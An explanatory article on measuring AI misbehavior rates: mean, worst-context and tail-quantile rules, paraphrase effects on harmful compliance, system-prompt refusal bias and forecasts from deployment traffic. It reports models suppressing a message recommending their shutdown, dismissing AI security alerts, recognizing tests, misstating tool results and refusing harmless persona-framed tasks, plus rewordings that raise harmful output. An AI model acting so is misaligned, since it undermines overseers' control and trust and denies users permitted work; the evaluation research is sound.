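# Mean, worst-context and tail-quantile measures of an AI model's misbehavior

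## Contexts, misbehavior probabilities and the three rules

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to other text. With access to tools, it can also run code, search files or send messages. Developers train these models to avoid certain behavior, such as helping with a crime or lying to the user about having done work. People usually call a model "aligned" if it behaves as its developers and users intend, and "misaligned" if it does not.

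A model may misbehave often in a few situations, rarely in many others and never in the rest, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to reduce very many probabilities to one number. An evaluator can average over situations, look only at the worst one, or take a high percentile, such as the level that only one situation in a thousand exceeds. Each method can rank the same models in a different order.

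### Why the answer is a probability

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from Thinking Machines, explains that ChatGPT answers the same question differently because of this sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so in theory the reply is fixed. In practice it still varies, because a server processes many users' messages in batches whose size changes with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change a sum and so change which of two nearly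 equally probable tokens is chosen.

The randomness can change whether a model complies with a request or refuses it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws), and another language model labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests drew more than one label. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so a compliance rate of about 8 in 20 describes the model's behavior better than a yes or no. Even under greedy decoding, 5 to 12 percent of requests changed label between seeds, though Larsen attributes part of that to noise in the labeling.

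Twenty tries can only expose fairly frequent misbehavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised to get past safeguards. With a single greedy reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent of them. The share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. The 74.0 percent figure means that Llama-3.1-8B has a nonzero probability of misbehaving on most of these requests, which a single greedy reply almost never reveals. That probability may be very small, because a request with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply will yield at least one in 10,000 samples about 63 percent of the time. The figure therefore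 does not mean that the model is dangerous on three requests in four in any everyday sense.

### What p(c) measures

Each context has its own probability of misbehavior. A context is everything the model receives before it acts, including the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the company that runs the service), the user's message, any documents, the results of tool calls and the earlier turns of the conversation. A request is what the user asks for, and a wording is one way of phrasing or formatting it. The same request can appear in many contexts, because its wording, the system prompt and the conversation history can all vary, so it has no single probability of misbehavior. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a harmful request can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

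Let p(c) denote the probability that one sampled response in context c counts as the misbehavior being measured. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample k responses in context c and divide the number that count as misbehavior by k.

p(c) is the probability of a bad response in one try. If someone tries K times in the same context, the chance of at least one bad response is 1 − (1 − p(c))^K, which is often much larger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries at each request and the other got a single scored reply. If p(c) = 0.01, at least one of 392 tries succeeds with probability 0.98. Both results were called "attack success rate", but comparing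 them showed very little about which method was better. Temperature and other settings change p(c), so Chouldechova and colleagues treat them as part of the system under test.

Estimating p(c) also requires a judge to decide which responses count as misbehavior. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores responses on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have raised their estimates of p(c) or left them unchanged. In Larsen's study, two judges given the same instructions agreed on 89.1 percent of labels, and switching from one to the other lowered the share of unstable requests for Llama 3.1 8B from 32 to 27.3 percent.

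Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the true criterion that it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. If a fraction α of responses really are bad, the judge will on average report

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of bad responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. For rare misbehavior the second term can swamp the first. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of bad responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent will then show a rate of about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it judge error. The errors can also differ from model to model. In one constructed example, two systems with an identical true rate of 0.5 and a judge of identical overall accuracy come out at 0.46 and 0.6.

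### How often each context occurs

A context distribution gives each context c a weight w(c), and the weights sum to 1. The weights can describe real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to the chosen message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A fixed grader then labeled each reply, and the share labeled bad was their forecast of the misbehavior rate after release. This distribution leaves out business accounts, API use, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models.

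OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which Williams and colleagues used as a baseline, evaluate models on real conversations that had already led earlier models to misbehave. A model can misbehave often on these conversations and still misbehave very rarely in daily use.

Weights can also be wholly artificial. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) drew random numbers from a bell curve and turned them into strings of tokens using a second language model's internal representation of its vocabulary. Anyone can reproduce this distribution and apply it to every model alike. However, the resulting probabilities describe that distribution rather than any population of users, and they change if a different second model supplies the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as reference measures, not as estimates of how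 often the behavior occurs in deployment.

A misbehavior rate always depends on more than the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) explains that the observed rate is conditional on the model, the way of provoking the behavior, the scoring rule, the threat model (who or what causes the harm, and how) and the sampling procedure, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty for behavioral tendencies in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They define a propensity as a systematic tendency to produce particular behavior, and they object to the usual practice of reporting one summary score for it, partly because the score changes with the benchmark's mix of situations.

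### Three rules and a verdict

An aggregation rule is a function that turns all the values p(c) into one number. The three rules are:

- Mean rate: M = Σ w(c) · p(c), summed over all contexts.
- Worst-context value: W = max p(c), over all contexts c in a stated set S.
- Tail quantile: Q(δ) = the smallest number t such that the contexts with p(c) > t have a total weight of at most δ.

The mean rate is the chance that a single response is bad when its context is drawn at random according to the weights. The worst-context value depends only on the set S, not on the weights, so a context that comes up once in a billion conversations matters as much as the most common one. The tail quantile disregards the worst contexts, up to a total weight of δ. With δ = 0.001 it is the 99.9th percentile, so no more than one context in 1,000, by weight, has a higher p(c). The phrase "smallest number t" covers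 ties, where no value cuts off exactly the stated fraction. Jones and colleagues define the tail quantile as the threshold for the top 1/n of contexts and use it to forecast the largest p(c) that will appear among n contexts. A related measure, the tail average, is the mean of p(c) over the worst fraction δ of contexts.

Much of the difference between the rules depends on p(c) taking intermediate values. If replies are fixed, as Eshra and colleagues assume under greedy decoding, every p(c) is either 0 or 1, and all three measures depend only on the share of contexts in which the model fails. The mean rate equals that share, the worst-context value is 1 if the model fails in any context, and the tail quantile is 1 if the share exceeds δ and 0 otherwise. Eshra and colleagues instead get a graded picture by measuring how severe a response is, for instance by its length in tokens, and asking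 how much of the distribution lies beyond each level of severity.

A model passes if its aggregated number is at or below a threshold. Reaching this verdict requires choosing the behavior that counts, the set or distribution of contexts, the rule and the threshold. The first three choices have close counterparts in the scheme of Chouldechova and colleagues, who ask for a success criterion, a distribution of harmful requests, the test conditions and a method of aggregation. Their scheme is for comparing rates, so it needs no threshold. Judging whether a single model is safe enough does require one, and the right level depends on the number of queries as well as the harm. Angell and colleagues point out that with a probability of one in a million per query, a service that handles a million queries a day still produces about one harmful output a day. The choice of rule depends on the kind of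 danger, above all on whether somebody is searching for the bad contexts.

### Three models, three rankings

This example uses 10,000 equally likely contexts and three imaginary models. Model A misbehaves with probability 0.002 in every context. Model B misbehaves with probability 0.9 in 5 contexts and never in the others. Model C misbehaves with probability 0.05 in 100 contexts and never in the others.

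| | Mean rate | Worst-context value | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Model B | 0.00045 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Order, best first | B, C, A | A, C, B | B, A, C |

The mean is 5 × 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.00045 for B and 100 × 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.0005 for C. The worst-context value is 0.9 for B and 0.05 for C. Up to 10 of the 10,000 contexts may lie above the 99.9th percentile. B has only 5 bad contexts, so its quantile is 0, while C has 100, so its quantile is 0.05.

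Model B is the best of the three on the mean rate and the quantile but by far the worst on the worst-context value. The rules therefore disagree about which models pass a given threshold. At 0.01, all three models pass on the mean rate, only A passes on the worst-context value, and A and B pass on the quantile. At 0.001, B and C pass on the mean rate, no model passes on the worst-context value, and only B passes on the quantile.

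The other choices matter just as much. Removing B's 5 bad contexts from the set S, on the ground that no real user would produce them, lowers its worst-context value from 0.9 to 0. If those 5 contexts make up 1 percent of actual use rather than 0.05 percent, B's mean rate rises to 0.009, its 99.9th percentile rises to 0.9, and it ranks last under every rule. Lowering the fraction δ to 1 in 10,000 allows only one context above the quantile, which raises B's quantile value from 0 to 0.9 even though the model has not changed.

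B and C have nearly the same mean, although their failures are distributed quite differently, and real models show the same pattern. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests through Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a slight one. This raised the chance of at least one success in 49 tries, and an evaluator who looked only at the single-try average would have missed the change over most of the temperature range.

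## How rewording and reformatting a prompt change safety behavior

If every wording of a request had nearly the same p(c), an evaluator could test one wording and treat the result as a property of the request. Angell and colleagues found large shifts between paraphrases of harmful requests, but a large study of AI agents found that rephrasing an instruction made little difference. The results conflict partly because the first concerns the most harmful of many wordings and the second is an average effect.

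### Requests, wordings and samples

Suppose an evaluator picks a request at random, picks one of its wordings at random and samples one response. Let Y be 1 if the response is bad and 0 otherwise, and let p(r, v) be the probability of a bad response to wording v of request r. The variance of Y, a standard measure of spread, splits into three terms:

Var(Y) = Var[a(r)] + E[Var(p(r, v) | r)] + E[p(r, v) · (1 − p(r, v))]

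Here a(r) is the average of p(r, v) over the wordings of request r, and E is the average over the random choices. The first term measures how much requests differ, the second measures how much wordings of the same request differ, and the third measures how much responses to the same wording differ.

Suppose two requests, A and B, each have four equally likely wordings. The model misbehaves with probability 0.8 on one wording of A and never on the other three, while it misbehaves with probability 0.2 on every wording of B. Both requests average 0.2, so the first term is 0. The second is 0.06, all of it from A, and the third is 0.10, for a total of 0.16. An evaluator who tests one randomly chosen wording of A has a 75% chance of seeing no misbehavior and a 25% chance of picking the wording with a rate of 0.8, however many responses they sample. Any wording of B gives the right average.

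Larsen, who drew 20 replies per request, and Angell and colleagues, who drew 10,000 replies, both kept the wording fixed, so the variation they found within a request came from sampling alone. Most other studies draw only one response per wording, which mixes variation from wording with variation from sampling.

The split also shows where extra testing helps. Call the three terms V₁, V₂ and V₃. If an evaluator tests n requests with j wordings each and k responses per wording, the estimated mean rate has variance

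V₁/n + V₂/(n·j) + V₃/(n·j·k)

For a fixed total number of responses, using a new request each time gives the most precise estimate of the mean. But this design can't measure how much behavior varies within a request, and that variation can determine the worst-context value and the tail quantile.

### Rewriting harmful requests

To measure how much results vary between wordings, Angell and colleagues took the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling test and asked Grok-3, a language model from xAI, to paraphrase each one 25 times. They chose Grok-3 because it refused this kind of task less often than comparable models. It still refused four requests involving biological hazards, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. They asked only for paraphrases, not for attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so the results resemble what different users might type when they want the same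 thing.

They then estimated p(c) for every original and rewritten request. Many of these probabilities are too small to measure by counting, so they used importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights them to correct for the difference. The table gives their results for two randomly chosen requests, described here only by subject.

| Request | Model | p(c), original wording | p(c), most harmful of 25 rewrites |
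|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning a person | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Demeaning a person | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Demeaning a person | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Promoting prejudice | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Promoting prejudice | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Promoting prejudice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

For the second request, a rewrite that only replaced four words with near-synonyms raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses from about 1 in 8 million to more than 1 in 4. The worst rewrite for both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B was a different one. For the first request, each of the three models had a different worst rewrite.

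The last column is the maximum of 25 values, while the column before it shows a single wording. If someone had picked the "original" at random from all 26 wordings, it would have had only a 1 in 26 chance of being the most harmful. The table therefore shows how much the results vary across wordings, but not that the wordings in the test set are unusually safe.

The maximum of many noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues checked for this by drawing 100 ordinary responses per wording for a subset of 100 requests, and found that estimation error cannot explain most of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the original wordings and to 61 percent of the worst rewrites. The shares were 5 and 31 percent for Phi-4, and 17 and 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

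The smallest values in the table are much less certain. At a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², ordinary sampling would need about 200 billion responses to produce one harmful one, so nobody can check that figure directly. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B means only that none of the sampled responses was harmful. The exact sizes of the largest ratios are not very reliable, but the high probabilities for the worst rewrites are well supported.

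The mean rate also depends on wording, because a few bad wordings can account for most of a request's average. If all 26 wordings of the request about prejudice are equally common, Llama-3.1-8B's average p(c) on it is at least 0.28/26, or about 0.011, even if p(c) is zero for the other 25 wordings. That is about 80,000 times the value for the original wording.

### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

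The experiment measures the effect of wording only if the rewrites make the same request as the originals. Angell and colleagues describe them as generally equivalent in meaning, based on their own reading. They published ten pairs, and several do not match closely. One original contains two questions, and its rewrite keeps only the first. In another original, the user admits to wanting to trick a company, but in the rewrite the user just asks how to proceed legally. A third rewrite omits the violence that the user intends.

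A model that answers the milder version more readily may be reacting to a real difference in what the user wants. In that case, some of the measured spread comes from differences between requests rather than wordings. This explanation fits poorly for the rewrite that changes four words, which keeps both the question and its harmful aim. An evaluator could test the explanation by having independent readers judge whether the versions in each pair are equivalent, then repeating the comparison on only the equivalent pairs.

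The judge is another possible cause. It reads the request along with the response, so a softer request might change the score even if the response is identical.

### Paraphrase and refusal in earlier work

Researchers first studied this sensitivity by measuring accuracy on ordinary tasks, in work that *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) reviews. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes to spacing, separators and layout could greatly alter accuracy when a prompt included worked examples, and that the best format for one model transferred poorly to others. In the same year, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes found that instability often arose from combinations of design choices, such as the instruction's wording together with the structure of the examples. Salinas and Morstatter argued in 2024 that claims based on one standard prompt often overstate reliability. This work led to the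 recommendation to test many plausible prompts and report the distribution of results.

Heverin tested how consistently two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, refuse harmful requests when the prompt varies. He started with about 65 requests per model that the model had refused, and wrote 25 variations of each. Across 3,274 runs, GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent of the variations and GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent. But for 31.8 percent of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7 percent of those to GPT-4o, at least one variation drew a partly or fully compliant response.

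Since Heverin drew one response per variation, a single failure could come from the new wording or from chance. Even so, failures were concentrated in certain requests. If every variation had the same 5.3 percent chance of a compliant response from GPT-4.1, about 74 percent of requests would have had at least one failure in 25 tries, but only 31.8 percent did. The subject of the request explains part of this concentration. GPT-4.1 complied with 24 percent of the variations in one category of written text, but with none of the requests for executable malicious code. The style of rewording had a small effect.

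Heverin's results are weak evidence about the effect of wording alone, because several of the variations changed the scope of the request, for example by asking for less detail or a more abstract description. A model may reasonably treat those requests differently.

### Surface changes in agent tasks

The studies so far concern users who ask for something harmful, but a model can also misbehave while working on an ordinary task. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how changes to a simulated workplace affect "unsanctioned behavior", meaning actions the model takes on its own that people would disapprove of. In one test, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends shutting the model down. In another, it can dismiss a security alert about an AI system as spam.

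They built 11 such environments from six underlying scenarios and varied 12 factors independently of one another. Six of the factors are strategic, meaning that they bear on whether the behavior would serve a goal:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with people's goals
- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
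- whether the behavior would achieve its effect
- whether people can read the model's reasoning

The other six are instructions against misaligned behavior, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant filler text, the date of the scenario, and the name of the tag the model writes its reasoning in. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

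To separate the effects of the factors, they fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability of unsanctioned behavior as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − s₁ − s₂ − … − s₁₂))

Here b is a baseline for a particular model in a particular environment, and each s is the amount that one factor's current setting adds to b. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this formula the odds equal exp(b + s₁ + … + s₁₂), so changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio, whatever the other factors are.

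Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because differences in percentage points hide how much a rare behavior changes. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four points, but the first makes the behavior five times as common. Rises from 1 to 2 percent, from 5 to 10 percent, from 33 to 50 percent and from 96 to 98 percent all have an odds ratio of about 2. Effects also compound, so three factors that each double the odds raise a probability of 1 percent to about 7.5 percent.

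However, the odds ratio does not show how much a factor changes the mean rate. An odds ratio of 2 raises the rate by one percentage point in a context that starts at 1 percent and by 17 points in one that starts at 33 percent.

#### What explained the behavior

To compare the two groups of factors, the team fitted the regression with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic factors, all 12 and none. They measured how much the strategic factors improved the fit by themselves and when added to the non-strategic ones, then divided the average of the two gains by the total gain from all 12. The strategic share was slightly above half, with most models between 30 and 70 percent. The calculation covers 17 models because the data for the other six were inconclusive.

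It would be a mistake to read this result as showing that surface details matter as much as goals and threats. Among the non-strategic factors, the largest effects came from instructions against misaligned behavior and instructions about independence, both of which change what the model has been told to do. The surface factors did much less:

- **Tag names** had very small effects, and only a couple were clearly different from zero. One was a tag that appears often in published alignment tests, and it had a small effect on the most capable quarter of the models. The team takes this as some evidence that models have learned to act differently when they see it.
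- **Filler text** had effects that differed by developer. More filler went with more unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and less in Meta's. It made almost no difference in Google's, and OpenAI's models gave mixed results.
- **The date** was not among the factors with the largest effects, and its effects had no consistent direction.

The team also varied some details specific to a single environment. Small changes, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, had almost no effect. Changes relevant to the task, such as how serious an incident had to be before the model should report it, had large effects.

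#### Why the two experiments differ

For Llama-3.1-8B on the request about prejudice, the shift that Angell and colleagues found corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3 million. No shift in the agent study is nearly as large, probably for several reasons.

Angell and colleagues report the most harmful of 25 wordings, while the regression estimates the average effect of a change across many settings of the other factors. If a new phrasing raises the probability in some contexts and lowers it in others, the average can be near zero even though individual values of p(c) change a lot. The agent study also counted bad responses directly, so with a few thousand samples per model and environment, a change from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 would not show up. Angell and colleagues test trained refusals of openly harmful requests, while the agent study tests decisions in long office scenarios where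 one sentence is a small part of the context.

The agent study gives some evidence that its averages miss part of the variation. For selected pairs of model and environment, the team drew 30 responses in each exact configuration to estimate how well any formula could predict behavior from the configuration, excluding sampling noise. A regression that included extra environment-specific details reached about half of that limit on average, and the 12 factors alone often reached much less. The rest may come from interactions between factors, which a formula that only adds up their effects cannot represent.

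Differences between tasks were larger than the effects of most factors. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed unsanctioned behavior in 89 percent of 3,590 samples in one environment and in none of 1,448 samples in another built from the same scenario. Neither figure predicts behavior in ordinary use, because the team had adjusted the environments until the behavior appeared. The team also thinks some of the behavior, such as asking for confirmation before sending an email, could have an innocent explanation. When they left out the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts were much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

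### System prompts and the readiness to refuse

Users usually do not see the system prompt, and the company that runs a service can change it without changing the model. If a new system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may be better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may be refusing more of both.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification) at three levels of detail, with three versions of each. They ran 13 models with these prompts on the same user requests. The refusal analysis of ten open-weight models used 600 unsafe and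 250 safe requests.

Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are:

- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F). A higher value means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better.
- Criterion: −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]. A lower value means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

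The system prompt mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.553 across models under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first. It was lower under the refusing-first prompts in all 13 models. Average discriminability varied much less, and most differences between the eight types of prompt were not statistically significant. Average discriminability was highest, at 2.46, under the prompts that put answering first.

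More detailed prompts had a similar effect. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones, and to 0.363 with explicit ones that also gave a default action for doubtful cases. Discriminability did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

By a rough calculation, a model with a discriminability of 2.4 would refuse about 74 percent of unsafe requests and 4 percent of safe ones at the criterion for the answering prompts. At the criterion for the refusing prompts, it would refuse about 82 percent and 7 percent. An evaluator who tested only unsafe requests would see failures to refuse drop from 26 to 18 percent and might conclude that the model had learned to recognize danger better. But its discriminability would be the same in both cases, and it would make fewer errors on unsafe requests only by refusing more safe ones.

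These figures do not directly measure p(c) for harmful help, because the analysis groups all non-refusals together, including harmless alternatives and requests for clarification. The automated labels are also imperfect. A human rater agreed with them on 68.6 percent of 105 responses, and most disagreements concerned safe alternatives. The eight types of prompt also give the model different instructions, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone. The three versions within each type are closer to paraphrases, but the analysis pools them.

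### Personas and refusals of harmless tasks

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless tasks, and context affects this error too. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open-weight models to adopt one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and then to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. They used nine versions of the prompt, which combined three phrasings with three answer formats. Testing every combination would have been too expensive, so they paired each text with ten random combinations of persona and prompt version, for about 127,000 prompts per model.

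Refusal rates depended most on the task and the model. On average, models refused 1.4 percent of the logic tasks, 5.6 percent of the politeness tasks and 14.7 percent of the offensiveness tasks. Rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0 to 87 percent across models. Personas still had a large effect on some models. Gemma2-9B refused almost none of the offensiveness tasks without a persona and 13.2 percent with one. Across models, the refusal rate on the two sensitive tasks was 14.7 percent for a Black persona and 12.3 percent for a white one, compared with 4.3 percent for a persona described only as a man.

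Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, because a study with another task or set of models could have reached a very different result. They used greedy decoding, so their data contain little sampling noise. They identified refusals by opening phrases such as an apology, which can miss refusals that begin differently.

### Whether newer models are more stable

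In the persona study, later models from two developers refused far less often. The refusal rate on the offensiveness task was 87 percent for Llama2-13B, 23 percent for Llama3-8B, 6 percent for Llama3.1-8B and 0.1 percent for Llama3.2-3B. It fell from 17 percent for Qwen1.5-32B to 0 for Qwen2.5-32B. Personas and prompt versions also mattered less in these later models. For Google's Gemma models, the refusal rate rose from 0.2 percent for Gemma-7B to 13 percent for Gemma2-9B. All these models are fairly small, and none is recent.

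The agent study found no clear trend with capability in how much strategic factors explained models' behavior. Instructions about goals, independence and misaligned behavior affected models at every capability level. The most consistent trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts. Some of the newest models also recognized the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned at least the possibility that the situation was artificial in about 30 percent of the transcripts the team checked, so its sensitivity to context may differ in real work.

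Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested three recent commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like the older models, all three refused more often under the refusing prompts than under the answering ones. Because of cost, they tested each model on only 28 to 30 requests, enough to show the direction of the shift but too few to measure its size.

A low failure rate can also make a model look more stable than it is. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10 million tries with one wording and once in 10,000 with another, a test with 100 samples per wording will almost always show zero failures for both. The three models in the rewriting experiment date from 2024 and are small enough to run on modest hardware, so their numbers should not be applied to current commercial systems. A comparable test of those systems would need estimates of very small probabilities.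 The method Angell and colleagues used requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of most commercial systems do not release.

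## The mean rate over a distribution of prompts

No single wording of a prompt represents a model's behavior, so an evaluator can average the misbehavior rate over many contexts. This mean rate is useful for estimating how many incidents to expect, provided that the contexts are weighted to match the use in question.

### Computing the mean

An evaluator can estimate the mean rate in five steps:

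1. Choose the context distribution.
2. Draw contexts at random according to its weights.
3. Sample the same number of responses from the model in each context.
4. Have a judge label every response as misbehavior or not.
5. Divide the number of bad responses by the total.

Step 5 needs no further weighting, because common contexts turn up more often in step 2. An evaluator who draws risky contexts ten times as often as they occur has to give each response in them one-tenth the weight. This correction works only if the evaluator knows how much they oversampled the risky contexts. Usually nobody knows this for a hand-written set of test prompts, so the average over the set can't be converted into a rate in actual use.

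### What the mean predicts

The expected number of incidents in N uses is N · M, where M is the mean rate. This holds even if the uses are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The chance of at least one incident takes a stronger assumption, namely that every use draws its context afresh and independently of the others. One use then passes without an incident with probability

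Σ w(c) · (1 − p(c)) = 1 − M

because the weights sum to 1. All N uses pass without an incident with probability (1 − M)^N, so the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − M)^N

The individual values of p(c) no longer appear, so two models with the same mean have the same chance of an incident, whether their failures are spread thinly over all contexts or concentrated in a few. The table applies this to the three imaginary models from the first section. Its last column shows the result without the assumption, when somebody instead draws one context at random and uses it 1,000 times.

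| | Mean rate | Expected incidents in 1,000 uses | Chance of at least one, new context each time | Chance of at least one, same context each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.002 | 2 | 86% | 86% |
| Model B | 0.00045 | 0.45 | 36% | 0.05% |
| Model C | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 39% | 1% |

The shape of the distribution matters a great deal when the same context is used repeatedly. The context drawn for model B has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of the five bad ones, and if it is, about 900 of the 1,000 responses will be bad. The expected number of bad responses is still 0.45, but the actual number will very likely be zero and, in rare cases, about 900. Something similar can happen when a company sends the same long instructions with every call, or when many copies of one model work from the same prompt.

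The mean rate also counts all incidents equally, however serious they are. If an incident in context c does harm h(c), the expected harm per use is Σ w(c) · p(c) · h(c), so a model can have a lower mean rate than another but a higher expected harm. Evaluators usually deal with this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of misbehavior.

### Rates from real traffic

Real use is the most direct source of weights. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. To forecast the rate of each kind for GPT-5.4, they had the model answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. They fixed the forecasts before looking at what GPT-5.4 had done in real use, although they had improved the method after the model's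 release. They then ran the same grader on GPT-5.4's real replies. The table shows seven of the 20 kinds, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
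| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

By this count, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its tools in about one reply in 480. Someone who received 1,000 replies in typical contexts would expect about two such incidents, the same number as with model A. The expected number is higher for people who ask for many tool-based answers and lower for people who never ask for them.

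OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a public summary of the work, reports that the median forecast across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21. Across 60 pairs of model and misbehavior, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others and any forecast that got the rough order right would correlate well.

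Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with a tougher baseline, the forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on 8. So replaying conversations helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

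The method takes its prompt weights from an earlier model's users, and people may write differently to a new model. In this study, that mattered less than the replay's failure to reproduce the production system and its tools faithfully. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They warn against extending this result to models with very different abilities or tools.

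Rates also varied during a single model's deployment, and for the typical kind of misbehavior, this variation between weeks was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may account for part of the variation between weeks. A mean rate from production therefore describes a model during a particular period, and comparing two models across different months can't separate the effect of the model from everything else that changed.

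Outside evaluators generally can't do this kind of work because real conversations are private and laboratories usually can't share them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models was better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat can therefore give a rough idea of which failures are common, but it is a poor basis for ranking similar models.

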